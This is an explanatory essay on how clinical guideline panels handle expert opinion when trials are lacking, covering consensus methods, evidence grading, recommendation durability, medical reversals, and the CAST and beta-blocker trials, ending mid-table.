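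The two studies don't show how often untested treatments fail, because authors are most likely to compare a treatment to a parachute when somebody has questioned it. They rarely need to defend undisputed treatments, such as splinting a broken leg. Hayes and colleagues also found 13 practices with no trial, including emergency airway management, and some of those may really be parachutes. They note that lists of accepted treatments without trials contain about 50 entries, or 0.06% of at least 80,000 medical practices. This comparison is unfair to people who defend such treatments, because the lists were only meant to give examples. Still, the evidence gives little reason to accept an expert's confidence in place of a large, visible effect.

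### Who agrees to take part in trials

*Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues, 2018) reports the missing trial, fifteen years after the first joke. The researchers approached 92 people, mostly on commercial flights, and 23 agreed to take part. Those who didn't take part were at an average altitude of 9,146 metres when asked. The participants jumped from parked aircraft, from an average height of 0.6 metres, wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack, assigned at random. Nobody died or was badly hurt in either group, so the trial found no benefit from parachutes.

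The same thing can happen in a real trial when doctors already believe in a treatment. Suppose an operation cuts deaths from 20% to 10% in severe cases but leaves them at 2% in mild cases. Surgeons who believe in it operate on the severe cases and let only the mild ones enter the trial. Then 2% die in both groups, and a useful operation appears worthless. A randomized trial gives a fair comparison among the people who enrol, but its result may not apply to those who don't.

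Defenders of a failed treatment can use this argument too easily. Supporters of stents for narrowed kidney arteries have said that trials failed because doctors kept the patients who would have benefited out of them, yet *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine* found no randomized evidence that the stents help any group. This explanation can be checked if researchers report how participants differ from eligible patients who stayed out, which Yeh and colleagues recommend doing routinely. They also recommend running trials before a treatment becomes standard, while doctors are still unsure enough to enrol the patients most likely to benefit.

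### Checking an opinion-based recommendation

A reader who finds a strong recommendation labelled level C can ask five questions about it:

1. What would happen without the action, and how predictable is that?
2. Is the effect fast and more than ten times as large as any change expected without treatment, on an outcome patients care about?
3. Does the recommendation go beyond that effect, for example by preferring one treatment to another or extending it to people at lower risk?
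4. If the effect is not that large, has the panel written out its reasoning, with evidence for each step, and would any sensible doctor defend the opposite advice?
5. Did the panel look for good evidence and fail to find it before deciding that the answer was obvious?

Shocking a heart in ventricular fibrillation passes on the first two questions alone. The class I advice to repeat a heart ultrasound before surgery, if a patient with a suspected narrowed valve has got worse, depends on the fourth question. Few of those patients would die without the scan, so its effect across the group must be small. The scan itself is almost harmless, but it is uncertain how many deaths it prevents by changing the surgical team's plans, and whether that justifies delaying operations. Following the advice seems reasonable, but a trial could still change it.

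The ESC's class I recommendation to raise fuel taxes fails the fourth question immediately, since plenty of sensible doctors would oppose it.

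## How panels turn expert judgment into recommendations

Trials have answered some clinical questions, and a few others have answers too obvious to need a trial. For the rest, panels have variously made no recommendation, given advice labeled as opinion, made only weak recommendations, or recommended using the treatment only in research.

### What panels do when trials are missing

When the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and prevention, can't tell whether a service does more good than harm, it issues an "I statement" (I for insufficient evidence) instead of a recommendation. It did this in 2022 for screening older adults without symptoms for atrial fibrillation. Similarly, the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation judged the evidence too uncertain to say whether patients whose hearts have just been restarted after a cardiac arrest should get drugs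 to stop the rhythm failing again.

The ACC and AHA usually give advice and label its strength and the evidence behind it. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, quote an example from the 2020 guideline on heart valves. Before a valve procedure, doctors should calculate the patient's risk, using online tools if these exist, and discuss it with the patient. The guideline labels this a class I recommendation based on expert opinion.

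German cancer guidelines label some recommendations "expert consensus". In the throat cancer guideline by Dietz, Taylor and colleagues (2025), *Evidence-based guideline diagnosis, treatment, prevention and aftercare of oropharyngeal and hypopharyngeal carcinoma*, 136 of the 179 recommendations and statements (76%) have this label. Because its resources were limited, the panel searched systematically only on important or disputed questions and let its experts choose the studies for the rest. Dietz and colleagues say that many of the 136 rest on good evidence. One of the 136 states only that the guideline follows the official disease classification in dividing up the throat. The label therefore means that the panel did no systematic search, and good evidence may still exist.

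Another German panel used a similar label for the opposite reason. Wichmann, Hoenigl and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosis and treatment of invasive pulmonary aspergillosis*, did search systematically for evidence on a fungal lung infection in intensive care, but found so few randomized trials that they graded nothing and classed every recommendation as expert opinion. That includes the recommendation of voriconazole as the first-choice drug, which is based on a landmark study from 2002.

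Panels that use GRADE can give a weak, or conditional, recommendation. In 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) gave one for bedaquiline, a new drug for tuberculosis that resists the usual medicines. In one trial the drug raised the cure rate by 26 percentage points, but it also raised the death rate by 10 points, based on only ten deaths among 160 patients. The panel suggested adding the drug to the standard treatment, explained why the decision was hard, and asked for more research. Three years later WHO updated the advice with data from thousands of patients.

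Finally, a panel can restrict a treatment to research. In 2021 WHO advised against treating COVID-19 with ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, except in a clinical trial. This keeps an unproven treatment out of general use while researchers test whether it works, but it only helps patients who live near a trial.

### Whether to recommend anything

The case for always giving advice is that doctors have to treat patients whether or not anyone has run a trial. Without a recommendation, a doctor still has to choose, usually with less time to read the evidence than the panel had. The Task Force wrote that "Decision makers do not have the luxury of waiting for certain evidence" in GRADE guidance published by ILCOR, the same resuscitation committee. The guidance encourages panels to make recommendations even when their confidence is low. Clinicians seem to agree. In a randomized trial that gave more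 than 500 clinicians scenarios with sparse evidence, over 80% preferred to get a recommendation, though what they prefer may differ from what helps their patients.

A panel can also mislead doctors by making no recommendation. Doctors may take the lack of a recommendation on heart rhythm drugs as advice against using them, although in a cohort of 1,721 patients, those who got one such drug, lidocaine, had fewer repeat cardiac arrests and survived more often. A neutral list of options can instead make an unproven treatment look respectable. Clinics in many places offered stem cells for Parkinson's disease when researchers had published only two small trials, with 74 patients in all. Two patients in one of those trials had a major complication in the brain.

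According to Frontier Science's *When No Guideline Recommendation Is The Best Recommendation In Clinical Practice*, Michael Bretthauer and Mette Kalager argued in the Lancet in 2018 that where there is little or no evidence, panels should describe the choices, recommend none of them and mark the question as a priority for research. Other critics worry that a recommendation turns a guess into the standard of care. Once most hospitals perform an operation because a guideline recommends it, an ethics board may not let researchers withhold it from a control group, and then nobody finds out whether it works. Researchers did carry out the studies of bedaquiline, but a weak recommendation for a new drug probably leaves more room for research than a strong one for an established operation.

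Tricoci and colleagues add that a doctor who knows the patient may judge better than a committee that doesn't. Recommendations without trials also need long explanations, which make the well-supported advice harder to find. Their 2009 paper cites a US registry in which more than 115,000 procedures to open heart arteries, nearly 30% of the total, had only a class II recommendation, the class for uncertain benefit. The figure doesn't show that those patients got the wrong treatment, or that doctors would have done fewer procedures if the panel had made no recommendation.

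A weak recommendation that gives its reasons usually seems better than none, because the doctor learns how the panel read the evidence and can still disagree. This only works if panels are willing to label their weak recommendations as weak.

### Discussion, voting and private ratings

The simplest way for a panel to turn several opinions into one recommendation is to discuss and then vote. An ACC/AHA recommendation now needs more than 75% of the votes. Dietz and colleagues' panel instead published the size of the majority, calling more than 95% a "strong consensus", more than 75% a "consensus", and 50% to 75% a "majority agreement". With 30 voters, one dissenter still leaves a strong consensus (97%), but two reduce it to a consensus (93%). Outside moderators ran the panel's process, and two patient representatives had a vote.

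A voting threshold stops a bare majority from speaking for the whole panel, but it doesn't help if a senior professor speaks first and younger members keep their doubts to themselves. The nominal group technique is meant to prevent this. Members write down their views alone, present them in turn, discuss them and then vote privately.

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s, usually does without a meeting:

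1. An organising team writes draft statements and decides how much agreement will count as consensus.
2. Each expert rates the statements alone, in a questionnaire, and can add comments.
3. The team sends everyone a summary of the ratings and the comments, without names.
4. The experts rate the statements again and can change their answers. The team repeats this until the answers settle, often after two or three rounds.

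Because comments are anonymous, a professor's reputation gives their argument no extra weight. But experts can't question one another directly, and some drop out between rounds. An expert who sees that most colleagues disagree may also give in without hearing a good reason, so agreement grows although nobody has learned anything. The organisers also have a lot of influence because they write the statements.

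The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed in the 1980s, combines private ratings with a meeting:

1. A team reviews the evidence and writes a list of scenarios, sometimes hundreds of them, each describing a particular kind of patient and a procedure.
2. A panel, often of nine people from several specialties, rates each scenario alone from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 means that the expected harm far exceeds the benefit, and 9 means the reverse. Cost doesn't count.
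3. The panel meets. Members see the spread of ratings and their own position in it, and a moderator leads a discussion of the scenarios on which they differ.
4. They rate every scenario again, privately. A median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure appropriate for that patient, 4 to 6 uncertain, and 1 to 3 inappropriate. But if at least three of the nine rate it 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9, the procedure is uncertain whatever the median.

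If a RAND/UCLA panel's final ratings are 1, 2, 2, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8, the median is 7 and six of the nine members favour the procedure. It still counts as uncertain because three members think it does more harm than good. A vote with the same 67% support would have passed under the ACC/AHA's 2025 threshold and failed under the current one. The RAND/UCLA method doesn't push members to agree, so it is less likely than a meeting with a vote to produce a false consensus. The scenarios also help avoid vague wording. If a panel votes on whether surgery is "reasonable", one member may be thinking of a patient of 50 and another of a patient of 85.

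None of these methods protects against a mistake that the experts share. Suppose 21 doctors each have a 60% chance of being right about a treatment. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 83% of the time. If they all learned the answer from the same textbook, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, yet the vote will be unanimous and look like a strong consensus.

### Expert evidence and expert opinion

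A vote records what experts concluded, but readers also need to know what the experts had observed. *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* (Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman, 2019) separates expert evidence, which is what a knowledgeable person has observed or experienced, from expert opinion, which is a conclusion drawn from it. A surgeon who reports having operated on 100 men with prostate cancer, none of whom died of the disease, is giving evidence. If the surgeon then says the operation is effective, that is an opinion. The opinion could be wrong even if the observation is true, because many prostate cancers grow slowly and some of those patients would have survived without surgery.

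Schünemann and colleagues want panels to treat expert evidence like research. Under their proposal, the panel picks out the important questions that research can't easily answer, uses a standard form to collect its experts' observations before the meeting, pools the answers, rates their quality and publishes them.

For a guideline on catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, a rare disorder in which blood clots form in several organs at once, experts reported how many patients they had seen and estimated how well various treatments had worked. The panel treated the results like a case series, a report on a group of patients with no control group, and gave them the lowest evidence rating, very low. The exercise was still useful because each doctor would otherwise have relied on fewer patients and memory alone.

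The form didn't completely separate evidence from opinion. Experts can count their patients, but to estimate a treatment's effect they have to guess what would have happened without it. Asking how many patients got each treatment and how many survived would separate the two better. Even then, experts may remember their successes better than their failures, and two experts from the same hospital may report the same patients.

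The other main proposal is that a panel should normally accept no new evidence once it has finalised its documents, because experts often bring up new facts in the middle of a discussion, when nobody can check them. A WHO panel on cervical screening had to make an exception. It was about to strongly recommend that nurses rather than doctors perform a freezing treatment for abnormal cells, since nurses seemed to get better results. The panel then learned that junior doctors earn less than nurses in some countries, so the advice might have reduced access to treatment. It asked each member to state what they knew about salaries, so that everyone had the same information and the final report could include it.

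Panels that use a formal voting method still need to record what supports each recommendation. Schünemann and colleagues describe a guideline on Chinese medicine for skin problems whose panel voted using the nominal group technique. The panel drew on research, traditional theory and experience, but didn't record which of them supported which recommendation, so readers know that the experts agreed without knowing why.

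The proposal is still largely untested, as Schünemann and colleagues had used the forms in only a few guidelines. They admit that collecting expert evidence takes time and could lead panels to give it too much weight. But they expect panels to give it less weight, because a panel will probably trust a confident opinion less when it sees how few patients the opinion is based on.

### How infectious disease panels use opinion

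Few panels make this distinction. Nagavci and colleagues examined 66 infectious disease guidelines, mostly from international bodies, published between January 2018 and May 2023. Of these, 32 allowed expert opinion, 23 did not report using it, and 11 gave too little information to tell. Those 32 contained 1,465 recommendations, of which 448 (31%) rested on expert opinion or on a level of evidence that includes it.

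The second half of that definition matters because 16 of the 32 guidelines put expert opinion and weak studies in the same level. Only one of the 16 specified which of the two each recommendation rested on. The count of 448 is therefore an upper limit on the number based on opinion alone, as are the level C counts in cardiology.

The ACC/AHA's newer labels separate expert opinion from weak studies, which level C used to combine. In the 12 guidelines that Yao and colleagues studied, 504 of the 1,434 recommendations (35%) had low-quality evidence. Of these, 200 (14% of all recommendations) were labelled expert opinion, and the other 304 had at least some weak studies behind them. If those 12 guidelines are typical, the share of American cardiology advice that rests on opinion alone is less than half the share labelled level C.

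The infectious disease guidelines that allowed opinion made more recommendations than those that didn't report using it, 49 on average against 19. They were also less likely to report checking their studies for bias (19% against 78%). The choice of grading system, rather than the use of opinion, could explain both differences, because all 23 guidelines that didn't report using opinion followed GRADE, which requires a check for bias and doesn't recognise opinion as evidence. However, nine of the 32 guidelines that used opinion also followed GRADE.

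Even when panels label a recommendation as expert opinion, readers are left to guess what the opinion is based on. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* (Ponce et al., 2017) examined 69 guidelines that use the term and found 907 recommendations labelled as expert opinion. Panels gave no reason for the label in 91% of these recommendations. The type of evidence they cited most often was studies of a somewhat different question, and 40% of that evidence came from randomized trials. A follow-up study led by Nagavci in 2025 found five things that panels may mean by expert opinion: clinical experience, indirect evidence, low-quality evidence, reasoning from how the body works, and expert evidence in Schünemann's sense.

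Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019), in *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, object to dividing guidelines into "evidence-based" and "consensus-based." Even with good trials, a panel has to agree on whether a modest benefit is worth the side effects. They are right that every recommendation needs judgment, but readers still need to know whether the panel was judging trial results or relying on its members' memories.

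### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

Under GRADE, panels usually make a weak recommendation when the evidence is weak. According to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a strong recommendation means that all or almost all informed patients would make the same choice, and a weak one means that most would but some would not. A panel that is unsure how much a treatment helps can rarely be sure that almost all informed patients would want it.

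Panels often make strong recommendations even when they rate the evidence low. Alexander, Bero and colleagues (2014), in *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence*, reviewed the WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 that used GRADE. Of the 456 recommendations, 289 were strong, and 160 of those (55%) rested on evidence that the panels had rated low or very low.

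GRADE accepts this combination in five situations, and Yao and colleagues give an example of each:

| Situation | Example | Strong advice |
|---|---|---|
| The illness threatens life and the treatment may save it | A severe fungal infection, for which amphotericin is more toxic than the alternative but may prevent deaths | Use amphotericin |
| The benefit is uncertain and the harm well established | Cataract surgery, with the anaesthetic injected behind the eye instead of applied to its surface | Don't inject |
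| Two options seem equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | A lymphoma linked to stomach bacteria, treated with antibiotics or with surgery or radiation | Use antibiotics |
| Two options are known to be equally good, and one may be riskier or cost more | A mildly underactive thyroid, treated with hormones or left alone | Don't prescribe hormones |
| The benefit is uncertain and the harm may be catastrophic | Long-term artery disease, treated with two kinds of anti-clotting drug at once | Don't combine them |

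MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes these as cases in which the panel would have little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. Recommending amphotericin would give patients worse side effects without benefit if the drug turned out to be no better than the alternative, but advising against it would lead to some deaths if the drug does save lives.

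Many strong recommendations don't fit any of the five situations. Yao and colleagues report that reviewers judged 73 of the 160 WHO recommendations inappropriate. In the 12 ACC/AHA guidelines, 115 of the 200 recommendations based on expert opinion were strong (58%), compared with 117 of the 304 based on weak studies (38%). Yao and colleagues judged that only four of the 115 fitted one of the five situations. They suspect that panels feel free to be less disciplined when they use the word "consensus".

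Four out of 115 is probably too harsh. Guyatt, who co-wrote the paper, helped develop GRADE, and the ACC and AHA never adopted GRADE's rule because they treat the strength of a recommendation and the evidence for it as separate. Yao and colleagues also didn't check how many of the 115 could have been good practice statements. One of their examples of an inappropriate strong recommendation is the advice to discuss the risks of valve procedures with patients beforehand, which few doctors would dispute.

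It is more worrying that 113 of the 115 recommendations told doctors to do something, although three of GRADE's five situations lead to advice against a treatment. The strong recommendations based on weak studies were less one-sided, as 22 of the 117 advised against a treatment.

*Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* collects some of the reasons WHO panels have given for making strong recommendations on weak evidence. Some practices were already widespread and seemed harmless, such as letting women who plan a pregnancy manage their own folic acid supplements. Others were badly needed, such as decent living conditions for rural health workers. These reasons are sensible, but they don't make the evidence stronger, and a reader who sees only the word "strong" will not know about them.

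### Conflicts of interest

Financial ties matter more when a recommendation rests on opinion, because readers have no published trial results to check the panel's judgment against. Tricoci and colleagues point out that the expert clinicians who supply the opinions are also the people likely to receive speaking fees, consulting fees and research money from industry. Disclosing these ties may make panel members more careful, or may make them feel free to recommend a product because they have been open about the conflict.

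Dietz and colleagues' panel limited participation according to the size of each person's conflict of interest. Members who had received industry money for talks or articles could not lead a working group alone. Company advisers and consultants could join the discussion but not vote. People with an ownership interest could only send written comments.

Such rules can exclude the people who know most, especially about a rare disease that only a few doctors have treated. Collecting expert evidence on a form would ease the problem, because a panel could use a consultant's observations without giving the consultant a vote. The observations may still be biased, so Schünemann and colleagues want the same conflict rules to apply to them. Schünemann and colleagues also count a person's own research and professional loyalties as conflicts. These are harder to manage than financial ones, since a surgeon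 who has performed an operation for thirty years may have nothing to declare and still find it hard to say that the operation doesn't work.

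## How well opinion-based recommendations have lasted

A panel labels a recommendation level C when little research supports it, but the advice may still be right. One way to judge how much the label matters is to check whether the guideline's next edition keeps the recommendation. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) did this for the strongest recommendations in 11 ACC/AHA guidelines in *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice*.

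### From one edition to the next

The older guideline editions dated from 1998 to 2007 and the newer ones from 2006 to 2013. According to Healio's *Durability of cardiology guideline recommendations varied over time* (2014), the topics included atrial fibrillation, heart failure, valve disease, bypass surgery and pacemakers. Four reviewers listed every class I recommendation in the older edition and looked for its counterpart in the newer one. They counted each one as retained, as downgraded or reversed (if the new panel gave less definite or contrary advice), or as omitted (if they found no counterpart).

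Of the 619 recommendations, the new panels retained 495 (80.0%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%) and omitted 67 (10.8%). The results by level of evidence were:

| Support in the older edition | Retained | 95% confidence interval | Changed or omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A: several randomized trials | 90.5% | 83.2% to 95.3% | 9.5% |
| Level B: one randomized trial, or observational data | 81.0% | 74.8% to 86.3% | 19.0% |
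| Level C: opinion | 73.7% | 65.8% to 80.5% | 26.3% |

Level C again includes more than opinion, although Neuman and colleagues describe it as opinion alone. The table covers only the 448 of the 619 recommendations that had a known level, according to 2 Minute Medicine. The percentages and intervals imply roughly 105 recommendations at level A, 195 at level B and 150 at level C. The 9.5% for level A therefore represents only about ten recommendations, and a few different panel decisions would have changed it noticeably.

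Downgrades were most common among level B recommendations and omissions among level C, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Panels downgraded or reversed 3.8% of level A recommendations and omitted 5.7%.

Retention varied even more between guidelines, from 15.4% to 94.1%. The lowest figure is imprecise because it seems to come from a small sample. Its confidence interval, 1.9% to 45.4%, fits two recommendations retained out of 13.

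Some summaries of the study get the numbers wrong. NEJM Journal Watch says that 20% of all recommendations did not appear in the next guideline, but that is the share changed in any way, and only 10.8% were omitted. Cardiovascular Business says that panels changed or dropped about a third of opinion-based recommendations and one in eight of those based on a single trial, but the paper's abstract gives 26.3% and 19.0%.

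### Converting the odds ratios into risks

After allowing for differences between guidelines, Neuman and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 3.14 for change in recommendations based on opinion, compared with level A. The odds of a change are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this ratio doesn't mean that opinion-based recommendations were three times as likely to change.

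The next panel changed or dropped 9.5% of level A recommendations, which is odds of 0.105 (0.095 ÷ 0.905). Multiplying by the odds ratio of 3.14 gives odds of 0.330 for opinion-based recommendations, or a risk of about 25% (0.330 ÷ 1.330). Opinion-based recommendations were therefore about 2.6 times as likely as level A ones to be changed or dropped.

| Support | Odds ratio against level A (95% interval) | Risk, if level A's is 9.5% | Range of risk |
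|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, or observational data | 3.49 (1.45 to 8.41) | 27% | 13% to 47% |
| Opinion | 3.14 (1.69 to 5.85) | 25% | 15% to 38% |

The conversion is approximate, since 9.5% is itself uncertain and each guideline had its own underlying rate of change.

Surprisingly, the odds ratio for level B is no lower than the one for opinion. The simplest explanation is chance. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so the study can't show which level's recommendations were less likely to last.

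The adjustment also matters. Without it, the percentages in the first table give odds ratios of about 2.2 for level B and 3.4 for level C. Neuman and colleagues used conditional logistic regression, which compares recommendations within the same guideline. This can change the result a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose the panel for one guideline changes 5% of its level A recommendations and 15% of its level B ones, while the panel for a second changes 20% and 45%. The odds ratio is about 3.3 in each guideline. But if the first guideline contains half of all the level A recommendations and 90% of the level B ones, the pooled rates are 12.5% and 18%, and the odds ratio falls to 1.5. Pooling makes level B recommendations look more durable than they are because most of them are in the guideline that changed less. Something similar may have happened in the real guidelines.

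There may also be a medical reason. When a recommendation is based on one trial, researchers have already started testing the question, so a second trial may well contradict the first. Many opinion-based recommendations concern questions that nobody is studying, so panels have less reason to revise them. The downgrades at level B and omissions at level C fit this explanation.

The rates in the first table cover only one revision, and Cardiovascular Business puts the median time for an update at six years. If those rates applied at every revision, about 74% of level A recommendations would survive three revisions, or roughly 18 years, compared with 40% of those at level C. This probably overstates the losses, because recommendations that survive one revision are likely to be more durable than those that don't.

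### What survival does and doesn't show

Guideline panels may omit a recommendation because it was mistaken, but they also drop advice to save space or because a better treatment has replaced it. Sometimes they don't say why, as with nitrates for STEMI. Neuman and colleagues asked guideline bodies to explain their omissions, since each reason has different implications for practice. In the accompanying editorial, Paul Shekelle suggested that online guidelines link to a table of what is new and what is different.

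Downgrades are also hard to interpret. Penn Today, published by Neuman's university, reports that new research was seldom the reason for them. Many may have come from changes in how experts read the existing research. The study wasn't designed to establish the reasons, but if this is right, the study measured agreement between successive panels at least as much as whether the advice was correct.

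A guideline may retain a recommendation only because no one has tested it. Suppose a guideline has 100 opinion-based recommendations, 30 of which are wrong. Before the next edition, trials test ten of the 100 and show that three are wrong, and the panel removes those three. The retention rate is 97%, yet 27 of the remaining 97 are still wrong. The 73.7% retention rate at level C is therefore not an estimate of how often expert opinion is right.

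Level A recommendations are also harder to reverse, whether or not they are correct. The American College of Cardiology points out in its summary of the study that panels are unlikely to reverse one without several more trials, whereas a change in consensus is enough to alter level C advice.

Shore and Bradley, in *Opinion based guideline recommendations less likely to stand the test of time*, think the results cast doubt on giving a recommendation class I (strong) status without solid evidence. But the American Heart Association's *Applying Class of Recommendation and Level of Evidence to Clinical Strategies* (2019) says that clinical consensus may be very clear even where there are no randomized trials.

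The study doesn't settle this, since most of the class I recommendations at level C survived. It gives a better argument against using them to judge doctors. Hospitals, regulators and insurers turn guideline recommendations into measures of quality, and Neuman and colleagues warn that this is risky when the evidence is limited. A doctor can use judgment when a class I, level C recommendation doesn't suit a patient, but a payment rule based on it leaves less room for that. The next panel also has about a one in four chance of changing or dropping the recommendation.

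### Reversals in gastroenterology

Panels rarely recommend against something they used to recommend. In *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021) reviewed guidelines published by 20 societies from 1990 to 2019. They found 11 reversals across the 129 topics on which a society had published at least two editions. They counted a reversal only if the new edition advised against the practice and didn't simply replace the old advice with a new treatment or test.

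Even 11 reversals may be slightly too many. One Japanese guideline had suggested switching patients from warfarin, a blood thinner, to heparin before certain procedures, and its successor suggested continuing warfarin or using a newer drug, which looks like a replacement. In another case, a panel changed severe obesity from a bar to liver transplantation into a "relative" one, which is closer to a softening than a reversal.

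New evidence accompanied ten of the 11 reversals, and in seven cases it included randomized trials. By contrast, new research seldom explained the downgrades in the cardiology study, but the two studies counted different events. A panel can weaken its wording after rereading old studies, but it probably needs a stronger reason to contradict an earlier panel outright.

Four of the 11 reversed recommendations had originally been graded as expert opinion or the equivalent. One advised doctors to consider threading a catheter into the lung artery of unstable patients with acute liver failure, to check whether the patients were getting enough fluid. The 2005 edition cited no studies for this. The 2011 edition, also without citing studies, said the catheter was rarely needed and could cause significant harm. Gholami and colleagues think the change probably followed practice in intensive care, where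 trials had found little benefit from the catheter.

Some trial-based recommendations didn't last either. In 2010, the American College of Gastroenterology suggested considering pentoxifylline, a drug that improves blood flow, for severe alcoholic hepatitis. It graded this class I, level B, based on one placebo-controlled trial in which fewer patients on the drug had died. Nine later trials found no improvement in short-term survival, whether researchers compared the drug with placebo or steroids, added it to steroids, or gave it to patients whom steroids hadn't helped. The 2018 edition no longer supported the drug. Because the original recommendation relied on a single trial, it illustrates why level B might be as fragile as level C.

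Gholami and colleagues acknowledge that eleven reversals are too few to compare the levels statistically. They also doubt that the small number means the rest of the advice is sound, because researchers may rarely run good trials of advice that rests on low-quality evidence, and specialist societies may be slow to accept results that contradict their own practices. Gholami and colleagues cite a study in which societies' guidelines were more likely than journal editorials to keep recommending a practice after contrary evidence had appeared.

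### When researchers test established practice

Reviews of "medical reversals" start from the trials, so they don't depend on panels' willingness to revise their recommendations. A medical reversal is a trial result showing that a practice already in use is no better than an older or simpler one. *A decade of reversal* (2013), led by Vinay Prasad, covered ten years of articles in the New England Journal of Medicine. Of the 1,344 articles that examined a medical practice, 27% tested one already in use, according to Advisory Board (2013). HospiMedica reports that 146 of those 363 articles (40.2%) reversed the practice, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it and the rest were inconclusive.

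Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues extended the search to JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017, and to later years of the New England Journal, in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (2019). They found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomized trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, so they couldn't produce a reversal. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the share was 24%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applied a similar method to leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

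| Review | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals | 495 | 64 | 13% |

The 2013 result doesn't support Advisory Board's interpretation that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. Researchers tend to test a practice when somebody doubts it, and a leading journal may prefer a trial that overturns common practice to one that confirms it. Both tendencies raise the share of reversals above what a random sample of medical practices would show. The result also depends heavily on the journals and on how reviewers classify the trials, as the range from 13% to 40% shows.

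Some of the 396 reversals are better supported than others. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues found no review for the other 78. They also counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if they could show that anyone used it outside research. Their published examples include fitness trackers for weight loss and a sleeping pill tested in a trial of just 46 people.

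National guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots developed in 10.0% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. The stockings also caused harm, with adverse events in 5% of the patients who wore them and 1% of the others.

Of the trials behind these reversals, 64% had only non-commercial funding and 9% had only company funding. This would make sense if manufacturers have little reason to test products that already sell.

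### CAST and the drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is probably cardiology's best-known example of a trial overturning a plausible expert belief. Its results came out between 1989 and 1992, before cardiology panels graded evidence, so the belief never received an evidence level, though it would probably be level C today.

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress these beats, so doctors expected them to prevent sudden deaths. There was good evidence that the extra beats were common and linked to sudden death, and the drugs did suppress them, but no large trial had shown that suppressing them saved lives.

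CAST tested the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The investigators first gave them to 2,309 heart attack survivors to see whose extra beats they could suppress. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients (75%), whom the investigators then randomly assigned to continue with the drug that had worked or take a placebo. This should have favoured the drugs, because the comparison included only patients whose extra beats had responded. The investigators were so confident that they originally planned a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for benefit.

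Investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months. Of the 755 patients on these two drugs, 63 had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the excess came from deaths and cardiac arrests caused by abnormal rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

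The trial of moricizine continued, with a new early phase in which some patients took no active drug. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with three of 660 without it. The investigators stopped that trial as well.

The most likely explanation is that the drugs slowed electrical signals in the heart, which suppressed isolated extra beats but made fatal rhythms more likely, especially in muscle that was damaged or poorly supplied with blood. The extra beats were a sign of heart damage, which the drugs did not repair.

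Doctors had little chance of noticing this in their own patients. At the trial's rates, a cardiologist who treated 40 such patients for ten months would have seen about three deaths instead of one or two. Heart attack survivors sometimes die suddenly even without the drugs, so each death would have seemed to be caused by the disease. The doctor would also have seen heart tracings improve within days. Deaths rose 2.4-fold, far below the tenfold effect that Glasziou and colleagues suggest doctors can recognise without a trial. Pooling a panel's experience would have helped only if its members had kept records of similar patients who did not take the drugs.

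### Beta-blockers and trial evidence that aged

Beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, show how trial evidence can become outdated when other care changes. In the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (1982), researchers gave 3,837 heart attack survivors either propranolol or a placebo. After an average of 25 months, 7.2% of the propranolol group had died, compared with 9.8% of the placebo group, a reduction of about a quarter. Other trials of the period had similar results. In 2006, the ACC/AHA guideline on secondary prevention recommended beta-blockers indefinitely for everyone who had had a heart attack and could take them, at class I, level A.

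Care then changed while the recommendation stayed the same. Doctors now usually reopen the blocked artery within hours and place a stent, so less heart muscle dies, and they prescribe statins and drugs that prevent clots. The remaining risk of death is much lower. In the 1982 trial, about 4.7% of the placebo group died each year. In REDUCE-AMI, a Swedish-led trial published in 2024, about 1.2% of patients who got no beta-blocker died each year, though the trial enrolled only people whose hearts still pumped normally.

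The 2011 ACC/AHA guideline had already limited the recommendation for beta-blockers in patients with normal heart function to three years and lowered its evidence rating to level B. But no large modern trial had tested whether these patients still needed the drug. Three trials without placebos have since compared beta-blockers with no beta-blocker, selecting patients by ejection fraction, which is normally 50% or more.

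| | REDUCE-AMI (2024) | REBOOT (2025) | BETAMI-DANBLOCK (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Sweden, Estonia, New Zealand | Spain, Italy | Norway, Denmark |
| Patients analysed | 5,020 | 8,438 | 5,574 |
| Ejection fraction | 50% or more | above 40% | 40% or more |
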